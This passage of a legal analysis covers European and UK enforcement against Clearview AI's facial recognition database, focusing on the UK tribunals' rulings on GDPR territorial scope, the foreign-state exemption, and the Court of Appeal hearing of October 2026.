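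Criminal proceedings could make it risky for Clearview's executives to travel to Europe, which no fine has done, but without extradition they would not reach anyone who stayed in the United States. As far as is publicly known, prosecutors had announced no charges by early December 2026.

The EU's AI Act has banned the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases since February 2025. This comes close to describing Clearview's product, and the ban requires no weighing of interests. Fines under the Act can also be higher than the French fine. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a maximum of €35 million for violating another of the Act's bans.

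However, the AI Act may not cover Clearview as clearly as the GDPR does, because it mainly applies to companies that put a system on the market or into service in the EU, or whose system's output is used there. If Clearview sells only to agencies outside the EU, it could argue that the ban does not apply to it, even if its crawlers copy images of millions of European faces. Even if the ban applies, a regulator would still have to collect the fine in New York.

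### Effects without payment

Some regulators never expected to collect their fines. A Greek official told Solomon that the fine was a "strategy of name and shame". The Greek authority had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic weight. CPO Magazine argues that each fine raises the cost of entering the EU, because a Clearview office in Paris would give the French authorities something to seize. The sanctions may also deter other companies from copying Clearview's business.

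The first part of this argument is plausible. Clearview once looked for European customers. A client list leaked in 2020 showed contact with law enforcement in about a dozen European countries besides Sweden, and some agencies may have tried the software. But Solomon found that by 2025, people in the EU could apparently reach the tool only through a virtual private network that disguised their location. With more than €95 million in unpaid penalties, the company would be reckless to open a European subsidiary.

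The fines have probably helped to keep Clearview out of the EU, but the timing suggests they were not the only reason. The first large fine came in 2022. The EDPB had warned in June 2020 that using Clearview in the EU was probably illegal, and CPO Magazine notes that by 2023 the company had been avoiding EU clients for several years. Bad publicity and the risk to its customers had made Europe unattractive before the fines.

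The evidence that these decisions deterred other companies is weaker. PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public and believed to be registered in Belize, still operates, and IrpiMedia found several smaller services that accept cryptocurrency and hide who owns them. There is also still demand in Europe. In 2024 Germany's governing parties proposed letting the federal police use databases similar to Clearview's, after journalists used a comparable tool to help find a fugitive terrorist.

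Clearview also loses much less by staying out of the European market than it would by deleting European faces. In October 2026, the company argued in its British case that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The EU authorities have been ordering deletion since 2022, but Clearview has continued to sell searches.

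## The United Kingdom, where Clearview went to court

Clearview never appeared before the French restricted committee, but it did appeal when the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, fined it. British judges have therefore heard both sides on whether a company with no office in a country can come under the GDPR because its search engine involves monitoring the behaviour of people there. The CNIL concluded, unopposed, that it can. The UK GDPR, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, has almost the same wording on this point.

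### The notices of May 2022

The Commissioner's office and its Australian counterpart began investigating Clearview together in July 2020, according to Clifford Chance's *Clearview AI appeals the ICO's monetary penalty notice* (2023). On 18 May 2022 the Commissioner issued two notices. The first fined Clearview £7,552,800 (then about €9 million), less than half the French fine and less than half the roughly £17 million the office had first proposed. The second, an enforcement notice, ordered the company to stop collecting UK residents' personal data from the public internet and delete what it had, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO seeks to appeal data privacy decision on Clearview AI*.

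The Commissioner found more breaches than the CNIL did. Both regulators held that Clearview had no legal basis for processing people's data and had failed to respect the rights of access and erasure. The Commissioner also found breaches of Article 9, on biometric data, and Article 14, on informing people. He found further breaches of the rights to have data corrected, to object to processing and not to be subject to certain automated decisions, and of the duty to assess the risks of processing in advance.

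Between June 2019 and March 2020, Clearview let a small number of British clients try its search engine, and they ran 721 searches. The Commissioner relied on this trial when he set the fine, but at the first court hearing his lawyers did not argue that it gave him jurisdiction. The later rulings therefore concern Clearview's service to clients abroad, which makes them easier to apply to France, where the company denied having any customers.

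### Clearview's victory in 2023

On 29 June 2022, Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the Commissioner's decisions. The company disputed both the breaches and the Commissioner's jurisdiction, and the tribunal dealt with jurisdiction first. It ruled on 17 October 2023, almost eleven months after the hearing, and apologised for the delay.

The GDPR does not define behaviour, so the tribunal suggested, as a test, that a description of someone's behaviour will include a verb. A person's height or date of birth is not behaviour, but where they are, what they are doing and whom they associate with can be. The search results in evidence showed people's jobs, relationships, drinking habits and arrests.

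Like the CNIL, the tribunal took its test of monitoring from Recital 24. It held that "tracking" a person could include establishing where they were on a single occasion, so it agreed that one search could be enough. Identifying a stranger would not be monitoring by itself, but police also use the results to work out what a suspect has done or where they will be. The tribunal gave less weight to Clearview's alerts for new matches, because an alert shows only that a crawler has copied a picture, which may have been online for years. Alerts could still be monitoring if a client used them to follow someone's pictures over time.

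In the tribunal's view, only Clearview's clients did the monitoring. It described computing templates and grouping similar ones as "an automated, mathematical exercise" that revealed nothing about behaviour. But the clients could not have done their monitoring without the database, and Clearview had no other purpose for it. The tribunal concluded that the company's processing was "related to" its clients' monitoring, which satisfied Article 3(2)(b).

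Clearview won on the GDPR's material scope, meaning the kinds of processing it covers, rather than on its territorial scope under Article 3. Article 2(2)(a) excludes processing that forms part of an activity "outside the scope of Union law", and the UK GDPR has an equivalent exclusion for companies abroad. Clearview's general counsel, Jack Mulcaire, testified that all its current clients were police or security bodies outside the UK and the EU, or contractors working for them. The Commissioner offered no contrary evidence. The tribunal reasoned that the clients' activities were outside EU law because one government cannot regulate another, and it concluded that Clearview's processing was too.

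Mulcaire told The Record that the ruling had vindicated the company's "common-sense position". The Commissioner welcomed the finding on monitoring but sought permission to appeal. The First-tier Tribunal refused permission, and he applied again to the Upper Tribunal in October 2024, according to the ICO's *Information Commissioner seeks permission to appeal Clearview AI Inc ruling* (2023, later updated).

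### Why serving foreign police did not exempt Clearview

The 2023 ruling gave no reason for extending an exemption for foreign governments to a company that sells them a service. On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal called this extension a "non sequitur" and overturned the ruling. Clearview's barrister conceded that the company had not based its case on Article 2(2)(a) at the first hearing.

The three judges considered three readings of the exclusion. Privacy International, which had permission to intervene, argued that it concerns only the division of powers between the EU and its member states, which keep control of matters such as national security. The Commissioner thought it covered everything beyond the EU's powers, including the acts of foreign states. Clearview wanted it to cover private companies as well, where their processing "intersects" with their clients' state functions. Its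 barrister called the client's upload and Clearview's search "two sides of the same coin", and argued that regulating the company would mean indirectly regulating foreign governments.

The judges chose Privacy International's reading. The EU's Court of Justice had held that courts must interpret the exclusion strictly. Clearview's barrister had compared the EU to a members' club, and the judges thought it would be strange for a club's rules to deal with non-members.

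On this reading, foreign states are still outside the GDPR because international law gives them immunity. That immunity can extend to a state's agents, but Clearview did not claim to be one. The judges knew of no authority that gave immunity to an independent company selling services to a state on commercial terms. The Commissioner's reading would therefore have led to the same result.

The judges also rejected the idea that Clearview's work merges with that of its clients. Clearview builds the database before any client asks for a search, and the client and the company carry out separate steps during the search. The judges considered these steps no more merged than those in any other exchange of electronic data. Under Clearview's reading, whether the law applied to a database would also have depended on who bought access to it, even though the people in the pictures would be the same.

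The Commissioner's barrister gave another reason to reject the exemption. If a British police force used Clearview, special rules for law enforcement would cover the force, but under the company's argument no data protection law would cover Clearview. The judges agreed that this could be surprising but did not need to decide the point. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* calls this possible result an "untenable legal gap". The gap would be wider with American police, because British data protection law does not apply to them either.

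### Who does the monitoring

The Upper Tribunal gave two alternative reasons why Clearview came within Article 3(2)(b). The first was that Clearview itself monitors behaviour, which the First-tier Tribunal had denied. The judges held that monitoring can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for later profiling, even if somebody else does the profiling. They relied on Recital 24, which mentions the "potential subsequent use" of profiling techniques. The Commissioner's side compared Clearview to a hotel that leaves a security camera running in its lobby, and the judges agreed that the hotel monitors its guests even if nobody watches the recording.

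Clearview objected that none of its staff can see the data and that it sorts pictures by face, not by behaviour. The judges answered that anyone who wanted to monitor people would organise the information by person. The evidence included pictures of one man with the same child over time, performing music, smoking and carrying a handgun, as well as his police mugshots. Clearview had gathered and sorted this information before any client needed to search for him.

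This definition is broad, and many companies store information that somebody might later use to profile people. But the judges accepted that gathering such data is probably not enough to meet it without some analysis and a relevant purpose. Clearview computes a template from each face and keeps the database only so that its clients can investigate people. Under the CNIL's reasoning, an ordinary search engine would have been hard to distinguish from Clearview, but it does not usually sort the web by face and it serves many other purposes.

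The second reason was that Clearview's processing is "related to" its clients' monitoring. Clearview argued that Article 3(2)(b) covers only whoever does the monitoring. Its barrister conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" if the words were given their ordinary meaning, but asked for a narrow reading because the law extended to other countries. The judges refused because Article 3(2) expressly applies to companies abroad. Clearview also said it could not know what clients did with their results, but its marketing had promoted the search engine as a tool for learning about people as well as identifying them.

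There was less evidence that foreign clients received pictures of people in the UK. The First-tier Tribunal thought it inevitable that the database contained such people and that each search compared their templates with the new face. It considered a match less likely, because foreign police mostly investigate crimes in their own countries. It still found that clients had more likely than not monitored people in the UK, and the Upper Tribunal let that finding stand. The finding matters only for the second reason, because under the first, Clearview is already monitoring people when it collects and sorts their pictures.

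Clearview also argued that it would be disproportionate to apply the whole GDPR to it because of a few British matches. The judges replied that proportionality affects whether to impose a fine and how large it should be, but not whether the Commissioner has jurisdiction.

The Upper Tribunal then sent the case back to a new First-tier panel to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal. It did not decide whether the £7.5 million fine should stand, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) points out. No court has yet ruled on whether Clearview committed the breaches.

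### The Court of Appeal hearing of October 2026

In December 2025 Clearview obtained permission to appeal, according to an update to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal listed the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds of appeal as Privacy International described them in its written argument:

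1. whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK;
2. whether its processing relates to monitoring by its clients;
3. whether that processing is exempt because it is part of a service to foreign states.

To win, Clearview must succeed on the first ground and on either the second or the third. If it loses the first, it is monitoring behaviour itself, so it comes under the UK GDPR whatever its clients do, and it does not claim state immunity for its own activities. If it wins the first and second, no relevant monitoring connects it to the UK. The third matters only if it wins the first and loses the second, because the case then depends on its clients' monitoring.

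Clearview argued on the first ground that its technology does not monitor behaviour, as Burt reported from the hearing. The Commissioner defended the Upper Tribunal's findings on the first two grounds, and Privacy International supported him. The group concentrated on the third, arguing that immunity belongs to governments and that a private company does not acquire it by working for them. After the 2025 ruling, its programme director, Tom West, had warned in the group's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* that agencies could otherwise outsource intrusive processing to companies outside the law.

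The first ground looks the most open, because the two tribunals disagreed about it. Both rejected Clearview's position on the second. Clearview's best chance may therefore be to win the first and third grounds together, which would restore the 2023 outcome. Even then, the exemption might not cover all its business, because some of its clients are private contractors and the Upper Tribunal found too little evidence that they exercise state authority.

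The Court of Appeal does not appear to have published a judgment by early December 2026. If it dismisses the appeal, the First-tier Tribunal can then consider the breaches and the fine. If Clearview wins, the Commissioner will probably lose both notices.

### What a British ruling can do for the French decision

The CNIL's reasoning is closest to the first of the Upper Tribunal's two reasons. The CNIL treated Clearview's search results as behavioural profiles and concluded that the company's own tool monitors people. The Upper Tribunal went further and held that monitoring starts before anyone searches. Its reasoning also helps with a weak point in the French decision, which did not explain how software that compares faces "evaluates" a person. The British judges considered it enough that a client might evaluate the person later.

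The CNIL did not discuss Article 2(2)(a), and Clearview had not raised it. The argument would probably be no easier to win in the EU than in Britain. The Upper Tribunal drew on a Latvian case in which the Court of Justice refused to extend the exclusion to road safety. That judgment binds EU courts, but it was only persuasive in Britain because it came after Brexit. But the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on a company that serves foreign states.

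A British judgment does not bind the CNIL, the Conseil d'État or the Court of Justice. Clearview did not challenge the French decision within the four-month deadline, so winning in London would not cancel the €20 million fine. A British ruling against the company would not help France collect the fine in the United States either.

The British case could still influence later European proceedings. Crane notes in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal* (2026) that the appeal concerns the territorial scope of both the EU GDPR and the UK GDPR, because some of the processing took place before the UK left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020. The Upper Tribunal, like the CNIL, used EDPB guidelines to interpret Article 3(2)(b). But it did not rely on the Greek, Austrian and Dutch decisions on Clearview that Privacy International had filed, because it did not accept new factual evidence.

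If the Court of Appeal agrees with the Upper Tribunal on the first ground, EU authorities could cite a judgment rejecting objections that Clearview never raised with the CNIL. If it disagrees, Clearview could cite the judgment in its defence, for example if Austrian prosecutors bring charges or the Dutch authority tries to fine Clearview's directors.
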